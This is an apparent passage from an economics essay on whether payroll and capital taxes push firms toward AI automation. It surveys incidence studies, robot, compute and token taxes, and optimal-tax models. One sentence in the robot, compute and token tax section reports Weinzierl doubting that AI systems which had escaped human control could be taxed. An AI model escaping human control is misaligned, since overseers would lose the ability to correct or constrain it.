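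In the task model from the previous section, a firm automates when *r* < *w*(1 + *τ*)/*ψ*. Hemel's proof shows that the profit tax need not change the machine's rent *r* relative to the wage *w*, but the payroll tax *τ* remains in the condition. In a footnote, Hemel cites the standard view among economists that employees bear the whole payroll tax, and leaves it to critics to show otherwise. If wages fall by the full amount of the tax, *w*(1 + *τ*) returns to its old level and the firm automates no extra tasks. In the earlier example with a $30 worker and a $10 machine, the cut-off would then stay at 3 machine hours. It would rise to about 3.1 if wages absorbed half the tax, and to 3.23 if they absorbed none.

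The third objection therefore depends on who bears the tax, as do the arguments of other sceptics. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the employer's payroll tax the only significant asymmetry left in a firm's choice between labour and capital, but argues that workers pay it through lower wages. Michel adds that the tax changes how workers behave, which is how a labour tax leads to automation in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

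In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Washington research group the Tax Foundation, Muresianu writes that the tax code "does not advantage automation". But the same article objects to the way states charge firms different rates of unemployment tax, because it pushes employers to avoid hiring and use contractors instead. This creates a similar difficulty, since unemployment tax is a payroll tax and here it changes what firms do. A tax that differs between firms is also harder to shift to workers, because a firm that cut pay to cover a high rate would lose staff to its competitors.

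### Would taxing capital more hurt workers?

The Tax Foundation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, mostly argue about the remedy, saying that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment, which would slow productivity and eventually lower wages. Both generally favour low taxes on business investment, which is a reason to check their numbers but doesn't make them wrong. The Tax Foundation opposes 2026 bills that would deny expensing to data centres, and ITIF describes its tax work as a search for ways to boost investment and competitiveness.

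Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* is the Tax Foundation's reply to the 2020 paper. The group's model predicted that permanent 100% bonus depreciation and immediate deductions for research would raise long-run output by 1.1% and add 230,000 full-time jobs. About 160 million people work in the US, so jobs would increase by roughly 0.15%. Nearly all of the gain in output would come from higher output per worker.

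In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, capital tax cuts also create jobs, but far fewer than an equally expensive labour tax cut. Watson's figures aren't relevant to that comparison.

Watson also cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found that industrial robots raised growth, productivity and wages without changing total hours worked. These findings are about the average robot, but the dispute is over the robots that firms would not have bought under different taxes, which could be much less useful.

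ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) denies that so-so automation is a problem. It argues that firms sometimes buy technology that doesn't pay off, but that firms that did so systematically would lose customers or close. This misreads the case against so-so automation, which doesn't depend on firms making mistakes. In the earlier example, a firm that chose AI alone at $175 over a worker with AI at $181.48 would save $6.48 and could undercut its rivals. The choice would still be wasteful, because $11.48 of the worker's cost was tax, and without it the worker with AI would cost $170.

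ITIF makes two stronger points. It notes that self-checkout, the usual example of so-so automation, looks worse if one compares a slow shopper with a fast cashier and ignores the time shoppers used to spend queuing. It also argues that equipment benefits firms other than the one that buys it. If so, the purchase deserves some encouragement, and a low tax on equipment may partly correct a market failure. The economist James Poterba made a similar suggestion when Acemoglu and colleagues presented their paper. He added that low taxes on software might make up for weak patent protection, but had no numbers for either effect.

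ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* warns that higher taxes on capital would slow AI adoption and research while China invests heavily. Lawrence Katz made the point about foreign competition more carefully in his comment on the 2020 paper. Automation that saves a firm very little may still keep an industry open when it competes with imports. He cites a French study that found automation raised employment in such industries but not elsewhere. Discouraging automation could then eliminate the jobs the policy was meant to save.

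### How the 2020 paper measured taxes

Katz and the University of Chicago's Eric Zwick wrote the two published comments on the paper, and both doubted the size of its results. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, focused on capital.

His first concern was the elasticity of capital supply, or how strongly savers respond to returns, which the paper put at 0.65. Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro had estimated it at between 6 and 14 from an early round of bonus depreciation. The paper's own formulas imply that the US system would be right at an elasticity of about 2.8 if labour is taxed at 25.5% and capital at 10%, as in the 2010s, or about 5.9 if capital is taxed at 5%. The code taxes labour too heavily if the elasticity is below those values and too lightly if it is above them.

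The wealth-tax studies that Acemoglu and colleagues rely on imply at most 1.9, even for the very rich. The higher estimates come from a temporary tax break, which firms may have rushed to use before it ended. Acemoglu replied in the discussion that capital may move easily between firms while total household saving changes much less. That seems fair for a country as large as the US, but a factor of three isn't a wide margin in this literature.

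Zwick also questioned the 10% tax rate on capital. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the tax rate on corporate profits from what companies actually paid, not from the rate in the law. Bonus depreciation lowers a company's tax bill now and raises it later, when the deductions have run out, so a few years of generous deductions can make the tax look lower than it is. Michel goes too far in attributing the low figure largely to this timing effect, because Acemoglu and colleagues value depreciation deductions according to when they arrive and subtract them from profits before working out the rate. Zwick himself calls it relatively uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital has fallen.

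But Zwick's remarks on timing cast doubt on bonus depreciation as a major cause of automation. Bonus depreciation changes when a firm gets a deduction, not how much it can deduct, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. In the earlier example of a $1,000 machine, expensing saved the firm about $19 at 5% interest, against a payroll tax gap of about $60. At 2% interest it would save only about $8. Zwick also thinks the tax breaks of 1981 to 1986 were more generous than recent ones, so a comparison that starts in 2000 shows a larger fall in taxes on capital than one that starts in 1985.

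Michel instead cites a top federal rate of 40.8% on wages and a combined rate of about 40% for the two layers of tax on company profits. These rates show how a very profitable project is taxed, but they are of little use for judging a marginal task. Watson makes this distinction and says that a full, immediate deduction reduces the tax on a break-even investment to zero. The Tax Foundation's account of the marginal rate on machines is therefore close to the 5% in the 2020 paper.

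It is harder to say which capital counts as automation. Acemoglu and colleagues count equipment and software but not buildings. Katz replied that even within software, some purchases help workers and others displace them, and that tax law classifies assets by type and lifespan, not by their effect on jobs. Zwick cited studies, including his own, in which firms or areas that invested more because of bonus depreciation also paid more in wages. That could mean the equipment mostly assisted workers rather than replacing them. The tax rate on equipment and software is therefore only a rough guide to the tax rate on automation.

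Katz considered linking a firm's capital taxes to whether it kept its staff, but expected that to cause new distortions. In Hemel's example of such a distortion, Moe's Tavern pays a tax on automation layoffs if it replaces a bartender with a robot, while a new bar that opens with robots does not pay it because it has nobody to lay off.

Katz also questioned the 15% labour market imperfection. Workers' bargaining power has declined over recent decades, and if workers no longer earn much more than the lowest wage they would accept, there is less reason to tax them lightly. He thought this could offset the fall in capital taxes.

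### What evidence can settle

Researchers can measure how much of a payroll tax comes out of wages, and how much less people save when the return falls. Reliable estimates of that saving elasticity above 3 would overturn the 2020 paper's main result for the 2010s. Researchers could use AI companies' accounts to see how much of a subscription's price pays for staff. They would find it harder to learn how many tasks cost so nearly the same with a worker or with AI that a 7.65% tax would change the firm's choice, but comparing firms that face different payroll taxes can provide some evidence.

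Whether Lisa should pay tax on her $60 depends on whether one thinks people who save should pay more than people who earn the same and spend it, and no measurement can settle that. Some of the dispute over the labour share is also about definitions. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the share in private business fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017, while Michel finds it near its long-run average of 69%. Both can be right, because Michel leaves out the income that only replaces worn-out capital, and software wears out quickly.

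The natural comparison for the employer's payroll tax is a world without one, which doesn't require choosing between Bart's and Lisa's tax systems. The size of the bias then depends on how far wages have fallen.

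## The case for taxing labour less without taxing AI

A government can have good reason to tax labour less even if its tax code does not favour machines. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give one such reason in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Rich countries rely heavily on wage taxes, and if AI takes over much of the work, revenue from those taxes will shrink as a share of economic output.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift more of the tax burden to consumption and economic rents, which are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. They would not tax the AI that firms use in production. They focus on how to raise revenue and set aside whether taxes steer firms towards replacing workers or assisting them. Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

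### How much labour taxes can raise

Even a 100% tax on labour could not raise more than the labour share, and a high tax also makes people work less. Korinek and Lockwood combine the two effects in a formula for the most that a labour tax can bring in:

highest revenue as a share of output = *S* / (1 + *εS*)

Here *S* is the labour share, and *ε* is the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1% more of each dollar. Acemoglu and colleagues used 0.7 for *ε*. With that value and a labour share of 60%, a labour tax could raise at most 42% of output, at a rate of 70%. If the labour share fell to 30%, the maximum would be 25% of output, at a rate of 83%. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of output.

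Output would probably be much larger by then, so labour taxes might still bring in more dollars than they do today. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, found that the labour share was fairly stable in most OECD countries between 1995 and 2021, after subtracting the income that only replaces worn-out capital. It fell in the US but seems to have risen in France, Italy and the UK. These figures end before most firms had used a chatbot, so they are weak evidence about AI's effects, but they show that the argument rests on a forecast.

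### Taxing what people spend

Suppose a government taxes all consumption at 25%. People then pay $125 for $100 worth of goods, so every dollar buys 20% less, whether they earned it this year or saved it long ago. Korinek and Lockwood show that this is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. For a worker with no savings, a consumption tax therefore has the same effect as a labour tax, but it also raises money from people who live off their wealth.

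Unlike a tax on the return to saving, it does not discourage people from saving, as Hemel's example of Lisa showed.

Taxing rents does not discourage investment either. If an AI company needs an 8% return to build a data centre and expects 30%, it will still build if the government takes half of the extra 22 points. But it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for a risky bet that paid off. In theory, a profits tax reaches only rents if firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. The US lets most firms deduct both, so it can end up subsidising machines that they buy on credit. Leaving AI untaxed would therefore mean removing that subsidy.

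Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes, but sees this as a small change, since most rich countries already have them. Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers, and would use the revenue to subsidise work rather than pay everyone a basic income. Korinek and Lockwood would subsidise work only if it had benefits that workers overlook, such as structure in their day, or benefits for other people, such as political stability. This disagreement matters for whether governments should go beyond abolishing payroll tax and pay firms to employ people.

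### Why tax theory leaves machines alone

The advice not to tax AI in production comes from the production efficiency result, a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that, under certain conditions, governments should avoid taxes that distort how firms produce things, even though governments have to use taxes that distort how much people work and what they buy.

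Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs a firm $30, including payroll tax, and AI can do the same work for $25. A 30% tax on business use of AI raises its price to $32.50, so the firm uses a worker instead.

Without the AI tax, the firm switches to AI, and the worker moves to another employer. Firms hire until the last hour of work brings in as much as it costs, so the worker produces about $30 at the new job. The economy uses $25 more AI and gets $30 more output, a gain of $5 from the same hours of work.

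Removing the AI tax might also change wages and prices, which could leave some households worse off. But if the government can tax each good and each kind of work at its own rate, it can adjust those taxes so that every household faces the same prices and take-home pay as before. People then work and buy as much as they did, and the government has the $5 left over to spend or give away. The government can therefore do better without the AI tax.

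The $30 includes payroll tax, and the firm is right to count it. Another employer would get $30 of output from that hour, so a firm that pays $25 for AI instead wastes nothing. The earlier argument that automating a marginal task does harm assumed that some of the displaced hours would no longer be worked. In the Diamond–Mirrlees setting, the number of hours people work depends on their take-home pay, which the government controls through labour taxes. If people work too little, the government should cut those taxes rather than tax machines. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a government that can set all its taxes freely.

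The theorem needs several conditions:

- The government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of work.
- Firms earn no rents, or the government taxes them away.
- Displaced workers find other work at a wage that reflects what they produce, and can borrow until they do.
- A firm's decisions affect other people only through prices, and the government can correct those effects with other taxes.

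The models that justify a tax on automation drop one or more of these conditions.

### When the tax office can't tell workers apart

A tax office can see what people earn but not what they could have earned, and it can't give a machine operator a lower tax rate than an engineer with the same income. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that firms should still produce efficiently if workers differ only in how much they get done in an hour, because a tax on machines could not change one worker's pay relative to another's. A tax on machines can change relative pay when machines replace some workers and help others.

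*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers, such as machine operators, and make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive. The government wants to help the operators through the income tax, but an engineer could work less and collect the same help.

Suppose an operator earns $30 an hour and an engineer $60. The operator earns $1,200 in a 40-hour week, which the engineer can match in 20 hours. If a robot tax raised the operator's pay to $32 an hour and lowered the engineer's to $58, the engineer would need about 22 hours to match the operator's $1,280. Engineers would then have less reason to cut their hours to qualify for support meant for low earners, so the government could give low earners more without losing the engineers' work. A very small robot tax reduces output very little, because the robots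 it discourages were barely worth buying, so the best rate is above zero.

The best rate also falls over time. In the paper's 2020 revision, it is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and then zero. In the model, people who have already chosen an occupation can't change it, so helping them does not affect their choice. But better pay for operators would draw more young people, who can still choose, into work that robots will take over. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the government would be tempted to restart the tax for each new generation of operators, which would defeat its purpose.

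Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, allow for many more kinds of worker but keep a single income tax schedule. Their formulas use evidence on how much robots change wages at different pay levels. Given current US income taxes, the best robot tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* Even if none of the employer's 7.65% payroll tax came out of wages, a robot tax in this range would offset at most half of it. Costinot and Werning find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality rises.

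Neither model strongly supports a general payroll tax cut. In both, the government can choose its income tax freely, so it could undo a payroll tax cut with a higher income tax. A flat cut also does little to change an operator's pay relative to an engineer's. A cut for routine jobs alone would do what the robot tax does, and more directly, but it would give firms a reason to describe as many jobs as possible as routine.

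It may even be best to subsidise AI at first. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into cognitive and manual, and assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers while traditional machinery raises it. As long as cognitive workers are the ones who might pose as lower earners, AI helps the government by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy subsidises AI and cognitive work and taxes traditional machinery.

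Once AI has lowered pay for cognitive work so much that office workers would consider manual jobs, the paper's advice reverses, and the government should tax AI and subsidise machinery and manual work. It proves which should be taxed and which subsidised but does not estimate rates, so it can't show whether the gains would justify the effort. In each phase, the paper supports lower taxes on work for only one group of workers.

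According to Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Henrik Kleven and Owen Zidar (2026) study the income tax schedule and show that automation calls for more progressive labour taxation. That points to cutting payroll tax on low pay and recovering the money from high earners. US Social Security tax does the reverse, because it doesn't apply to earnings above the cap. Bastani and Waldenström warn that taxes can become too progressive and weaken the incentive to work.

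### When displaced workers can't borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) drops the assumption that displaced workers can find new work quickly and borrow in the meantime. In its model, automation lowers displaced workers' income in the first few years, when they have the least access to money, and raises output later.

Suppose a firm invests whenever $1 today brings back at least $1.05 next year. A laid-off worker who has rent due and can't borrow might need $1.30 next year to make up for losing $1 now. If automating returns $1.10 next year for each $1 spent now, the firm automates at once, although the worker would be better off if it waited.

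Slowing automation therefore makes the economy more efficient even if the government doesn't want to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that it raises welfare by 4%, and they still find large gains when the government provides generous social insurance. The tax on automation would last about 40 years, until the displaced workers had found other jobs or retired.

A permanent payroll tax cut fits this problem badly. It would keep discouraging automation after displaced workers had moved to other jobs, and it would lower the cost of employing workers who were never at risk. A temporary cut for threatened occupations would be closer to the best policy in the model. So would loans for displaced workers, which would directly address their lack of access to credit.

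### When firms lay off each other's customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers spend less, and most of the lost sales are at other firms.

In their model, *N* identical firms each decide what share *α* of their tasks to give to AI. Write *s* for the wage a firm saves on each automated task, after paying for the AI, and *ℓ* for the sales that the whole industry loses when that worker loses income. Each firm bears only its share of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so the cost of fitting AI into the next task is *kα*, which rises as the firm automates more. A firm stops when the next task adds nothing to its profit:

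*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales and stop when *s* − *ℓ* − *kα* = 0.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 in AI, so automating it saves $70. Suppose also that displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay and that workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The industry then loses $35 in sales for each automated task, and if it has seven firms, each loses $5. If integrating AI into the next task costs $1 for every 1% of tasks already automated, each firm automates 65% of its tasks ($70 − $5 = $65). Acting together, the firms would stop at 35% ($70 − $35 = $35), and every firm would make more profit. No firm will hold back alone, because layoffs at the other six would still reduce its sales.

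A profits tax does not help. At a rate of *t*, the firm keeps (1 − *t*) of its profit, so it stops when

(1 − *t*) × (*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*) = 0

The bracket is the same as before, and it still reaches zero at 65%. A firm that gains $1 before tax from automating one more task gains 75 cents after a 25% tax, which is still a gain. A charge of *τ* on each automated task goes inside the bracket:

*s* − *τ* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

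With a charge of $30, each firm stops at 35%. The best charge is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), the lost sales that fall on other firms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't include a payroll tax in their model, but it would raise a firm's saving from automating a task, whereas the charge would lower it. If wages stay fixed, a 7.65% tax raises the saving from $70 to $77.65, and each firm automates 72.65% of its tasks instead of 65%. Abolishing the payroll tax would therefore have the same effect as a charge of $7.65 on each automated task, about a quarter of the charge the model calls for. An employment subsidy could make up the difference, but it would cost the government money, whereas the charge would raise revenue.

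The size of the charge depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Assuming they spend half their income on them makes sense only if the industry is a large part of the economy. For an ordinary industry, 5% might be more realistic, and the charge would then be $3. Economy-wide, the lost spending could be much larger, but the owners of AI would also spend some of their gains, and a central bank could cut interest rates to offset some of the loss. The basic model leaves out both. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their income in the industry, firms still automate too much in most cases, but by less.

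In the model, if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such moves are unlikely, because displaced workers have usually had large and lasting pay losses.

### Who would pay for a payroll tax cut

Automation may strain public budgets even without a payroll tax cut. Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect for the EU, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. If a government taxed labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and automation shifted 5% of the economy's income from workers to owners, tax revenue would fall by 1% of the economy's income.

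In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Automating a task initially saves 20% of its cost. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of value added, almost entirely because the tax base shifts towards capital. Tax revenue grows, but more slowly than the economy.

The result depends on what happens to public services. Bastani and colleagues assume that people want more of them as they get richer and that governments provide them. If governments kept services at their current level, the deficit would fall by 1.5% of value added. Services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The deficit grows least in Luxembourg and the Netherlands and over three times as much in Greece and Slovakia, mainly because the gap between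 taxes on labour and capital varies by country.

Unlike AI that replaces workers, AI that assists them does not shift the tax base. It raises the deficit if it makes private-sector workers more productive than public-sector ones, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

Cutting payroll tax would cost much more. US payroll taxes raise about a third of federal revenue, so the employer's half raises about a sixth. If federal taxes make up two-thirds of all US taxes, abolishing the employer's half would cost roughly 2.8% of output. Consumption is about two-thirds of output, so a consumption tax of around 4.2% could replace the lost revenue.

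The swap would not lower the cost of labour by the full 7.65% if workers asked for higher pay to cover higher prices. A worker who now costs $1,076.50 would cost $1,000 if the wage did not change, and $1,042 if it rose by 4.2%, which would leave employers with less than half of the saving. They would keep some because retired people and people living off their wealth would pay part of the consumption tax.

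The swap would also make the budget less sensitive to automation. In the example above, a government that cut its labour tax from 40% to 30% would lose revenue worth 0.5% of total income, rather than 1%, when the same 5% of income shifted from labour to capital. If AI replaces a lot of labour, this is the strongest argument for Korinek and Lockwood's approach, and it holds even if payroll taxes don't affect what firms automate.

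### Robot, compute and token taxes

A robot tax applies to owning or using robots, a compute tax to AI chips or computing power, and a token tax to the text and images that AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to households. For now, they would not tax robots or computing power, because those taxes discourage investment in production.

The earlier example shows which taxes change a firm's choice between assisting a worker and replacing one. The firm can pay $161.48 for a worker's time plus $20 for AI, or $175 for AI alone. The table assumes that wages are fixed, AI companies pass on to customers any tax on sales or chips, and chips make up half the price of AI.

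| Taxes | Worker with AI | AI alone | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax only | $181.48 | $175.00 | AI alone |
| No payroll tax | $170.00 | $175.00 | Worker with AI |
| Payroll tax and a 7.65% robot tax | $181.48 | $175.00 | AI alone |
| Payroll tax and a 7.65% tax on AI chips | $182.24 | $181.69 | AI alone |
| Payroll tax and a 7.65% token tax on everyone | $183.01 | $188.39 | Worker with AI |
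| Payroll tax and a 7.65% token tax on households | $181.48 | $175.00 | AI alone |
| Payroll tax and a higher tax on AI companies' rents | $181.48 | $175.00 | AI alone |
| Payroll tax and a $10 charge on tasks AI does alone | $181.48 | $185.00 | Worker with AI |

The robot tax does nothing here because the AI is software. The tax on chips helps but is too small, since it raises the price of AI by less than 4%.

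A token tax at the same rate as the payroll tax would raise the price of AI by the same percentage as the payroll tax raises the cost of workers, provided that tokens make up the whole price of AI. For every task, the option that is cheapest without either tax would then be cheapest with both. Abolishing the payroll tax would give the same cost ranking without making AI more expensive. A token tax would also push firms towards older software and machines, which don't use tokens.

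Economists who want to slow automation have reason to tax business use of AI, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes, the economist Simon Johnson thinks a compute tax is worth considering as a way to slow automation. Korinek and Lockwood accept one exception to their exemption. Work by Korinek and Stiglitz suggests that when redistribution is costly, a tax on technology that displaces workers can lead developers to build tools that help workers instead. The effect fades once AI has made most labour nearly worthless.

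A household token tax could still influence automation outside firms. It would make an AI tutor more expensive compared with a human one, so families might choose the human.

Some people would tax AI for reasons unrelated to how firms use it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that if AI could do every job, only policies that share out the income from capital, including computing power and robots, would reduce inequality for long. Korinek and Lockwood also expect taxes on AI capital to be necessary if AI systems come to own most of it and reinvest what they earn, and suggest a rate of around 4% a year. Weinzierl doubts that people could tax AI systems that had escaped human control.

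Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe several US proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to pay a one-off tax in shares, which would go into a public fund. This would not change the cost of using AI for one more task, so it should have little effect on how firms use it. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. This raises the cost of each task, but if electricity made up a tenth of AI's price, a 10% tax on it would add only 1% to that price.

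A charge on tasks that AI does alone targets the firm's choice most precisely, but it is also the hardest to collect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records. Those records would not show whether a firm's remaining employee had done the work with AI's help or only clicked "approve". Token taxes avoid that problem, but officials would still have to distinguish AI from other computing, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxes could drive the computing abroad.

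In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) object to any fixed tax or subsidy on AI because even the heads of AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace workers or complement them. A tax that discourages replacement could also discourage useful assistance. With a 7.65% token tax, the $155 assisting tool from the earlier example would cost $166.86, more than the $161.48 of work it saves, so the firm would not buy it.

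The government can cut payroll taxes without guessing what AI will do, but the cut can discourage that purchase too, as the same example showed. The cut changes the firm's choice only if wages do not rise enough to offset it.

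## Who bears a payroll tax, the firm or the worker

A payroll tax can push a firm towards AI only to the extent that lower wages do not offset it, so pass-through to wages comes before any question about how firms react to expensive labour:

rise in labour cost = tax rise × (1 − pass-through)

In the earlier example, a firm can pay $150 for a worker's time plus $20 for AI to assist, or $175 for AI alone. The 7.65% tax then has these effects:

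| Pass-through to wages | Rise in labour cost | Worker with AI | AI alone | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.65% | $181.48 | $175.00 | AI alone |
| 50% | 3.8% | $175.74 | $175.00 | AI alone |
| 100% | 0% | $170.00 | $175.00 | Worker with AI |

If wages absorb 50% of the tax, the firm still replaces the worker, but saves only 74 cents by doing so. The width of the range of AI prices in which the tax changes the firm's choice halves, from $11.48 to $5.74. The part of the tax that wages do not absorb raises the cost of labour, whether the firm's owners then accept lower profits or its customers pay higher prices.

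### The standard prediction

Official US statistics on who pays federal taxes are also based on the view Hemel cites, that workers bear the whole tax, according to *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019). The reasoning is that most people work about as much whatever the pay, while firms can easily employ fewer people. So when a tax makes workers more expensive, firms hire less, and people competing for the remaining jobs accept lower pay until hiring recovers.

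Kugler and Kugler (2008), in *Labor Market Effects of Payroll Taxes in Developing Countries*, use a model of this kind that also allows for the benefits the tax pays for. Write *ε* for the percentage by which people work more when pay rises by 1%, and *η* for the percentage by which firms cut employment when labour costs 1% more. Write *b* for the value that workers put on a dollar of the benefits, so that *b* = 1 if they value the benefits at full cost. For a small tax, the model implies

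pass-through = (*η* + *bε*) / (*η* + *ε*)

Wages fall by the full amount of the tax if workers value the benefits it funds at their full cost, if workers work the same hours whatever the pay, or if firms' demand for labour is infinitely elastic. Otherwise, wages absorb only part of the tax. If *ε* is 0.7, the value Acemoglu and colleagues used, and *η* is 0.5, wages absorb 42% of the tax when workers place no value on the benefits and 71% when they value them at half their cost. If *η* is 3 instead, wages absorb 81% even when workers place no value on the benefits.

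### Chile and Colombia

The best-known evidence for full pass-through to wages comes from Chile. *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation* (Gruber, 1997) studied the privatisation of the country's social security system, which cut the average payroll tax in a sample of manufacturing firms from 30% to 5% over six years. Wages rose by the full amount of the tax cut, and employment did not change.

Gruber worried about errors in his data on each firm's tax payments and average wages. Suppose a firm pays $100 in wages and $20 in tax, but the census records the wages as $110. Pay then seems 10% higher and the tax rate seems to be 18.2% instead of 20%, so the mistake looks like a tax cut that went to the workers. Gruber tried several ways to avoid this problem, and all of them showed full pass-through.

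Colombia, by contrast, passed a reform in 1993 that raised payroll taxes for pensions and health by at least 10.5 percentage points over the next few years. Kugler and Kugler followed 235 manufacturing plants from 1982 to 1996 and compared years at similar points in the business cycle. They found that a 10-point rise in the tax lowered wages by 1.4% to 2.3% and employment by 4% to 5%. Wages absorbed about a fifth of the tax, so labour costs rose by roughly 8%, and plants cut employment by a little over half a per cent for each 1% rise in those costs. Errors in recorded wages would make pass-through to wages look too high, so the low Colombian figure is easier to believe than the high Chilean one.

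Whether the tax was raised or cut may explain part of the gap. Employers can pass on a tax cut by raising pay, which workers are unlikely to resist, but passing on a tax increase means cutting pay or holding back raises.

### Sweden's cut for young workers

A Swedish tax cut came close to a controlled test. Employers there paid a flat 31.4% tax on all wages until 2007, when a new government began cutting the rate for young workers to reduce youth unemployment. By 2009 the rate was 15.5% for workers turning 26 or younger that year. A 26-year-old therefore cost an employer 12.1% less than a 27-year-old on the same salary, and the younger worker kept the same entitlement to benefits.

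Under the standard theory, employers should have competed for the cheaper workers until higher pay closed the gap in labour costs. Saez and colleagues plotted monthly pay against age and found no jump at the cut-off, even five or six years into the reform. Employers kept the entire tax saving on each young worker relative to a slightly older one.

Saez and colleagues then checked the obvious explanations for why the tax cut had not raised young workers' pay. Old contracts that fixed people's pay don't seem to be the reason, since the pattern was the same for new hires. Nor do minimum wages that held young workers' pay above the market level, since employers kept about 97% of the saving even among the best-paid fifth of workers at each age. Saez and colleagues suspect fairness norms inside firms, perhaps backed by unions, since an employer would find it hard to pay a 26-year-old more than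 a 27-year-old for the same job. About 90% of Swedish employees work under collective agreements.

Because young workers had become cheaper to employ, their employment rate rose by about 2 percentage points, or roughly 0.2% for each 1% fall in their cost.

The second half of the study compares firms where young workers earned about a third of the payroll before the reform with firms where they earned about an eighth. The first group got a larger tax cut, initially worth an extra 2.4% of payroll. Relative to the second group, its workforce rose by 4.6%, its sales by 3.1% and its profits by 8.1%.

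Its total assets, which include financial holdings as well as machines and other capital, also rose by 5.8%. The increase drops to a statistically insignificant 1.6% in a wider sample that includes firms that opened or closed during the period. Cheaper labour did not lead these firms to run down their equipment. The tax cut gave them a reason to use young workers instead of machines, but it also gave them cash, and firms that were short of cash seem to have spent it on both. Newer firms, which usually find it harder to borrow, increased their workforce by 5.4%, compared with 1.7% for older ones. If a government cuts payroll tax to slow automation, some firms may therefore spend part of the saving on automation.

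Firms with many young workers also raised everyone's pay. Workers already too old for the tax cut earned 2.6% more than similar people at the comparison firms, close to the firms' 2.4% tax saving. Within that group, people in their thirties with below-median pay gained 4.1%, while those with above-median pay gained 1.8%. The average cost of a worker, including the tax, barely changed.

Comparing people on either side of the age limit shows no pass-through from the reform, while comparing firms shows nearly full pass-through. For a firm choosing between people and machines, the reform made young workers much cheaper and their older colleagues slightly more expensive.

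According to Guo (2023), in *Payroll Tax Incidence*, a 2021 follow-up by the same three economists found that the employment gains persisted after workers became too old to qualify for the tax break.

### Brazil's cut for whole firms

If fairness norms were the main reason that Swedish wages did not move, a tax cut that covers everyone in a firm should raise wages more easily. Brazil introduced one at the end of 2011. Lobel (2021) describes in *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation* how eligible firms stopped paying a 20% payroll tax and instead paid 1% to 2.5% of their revenue, excluding exports. Eligibility depended on a firm's sector or products, and the rules could look arbitrary, since hotels qualified but motels did not.

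Even so, little of the saving reached workers. In the finished study, part of *Essays on Public Economics*, Lobel (2024) estimates that consumers bear 65% of the payroll tax, firm owners 23% and workers 12%. Employment, profits and wages rose after the cut, but the wage gains went mostly to the best-paid staff. Lobel argues that a model of competitive markets cannot produce this pattern and uses one in which firms have power over both prices and wages.

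Pass-through of 12% means that the other 88% of the tax adds to the cost of labour. Customers paid for most of that, but a firm that can charge its customers for an expensive worker still saves money by using a machine. Capital at the Brazilian firms fell after the cut, which is the opposite of the Swedish result and what we would expect if the case against labour taxes is right. The design of the reform may have contributed, because it replaced a payroll tax with a tax on revenue, which is the same whether a person or a machine does the work. This made people cheaper relative to machines.

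### American unemployment taxes

US evidence is scarce because the federal payroll tax rarely changes and applies to nearly everyone. State unemployment insurance taxes do vary. A firm whose former staff claim more benefits pays a higher rate in later years, up to a maximum set by the state.

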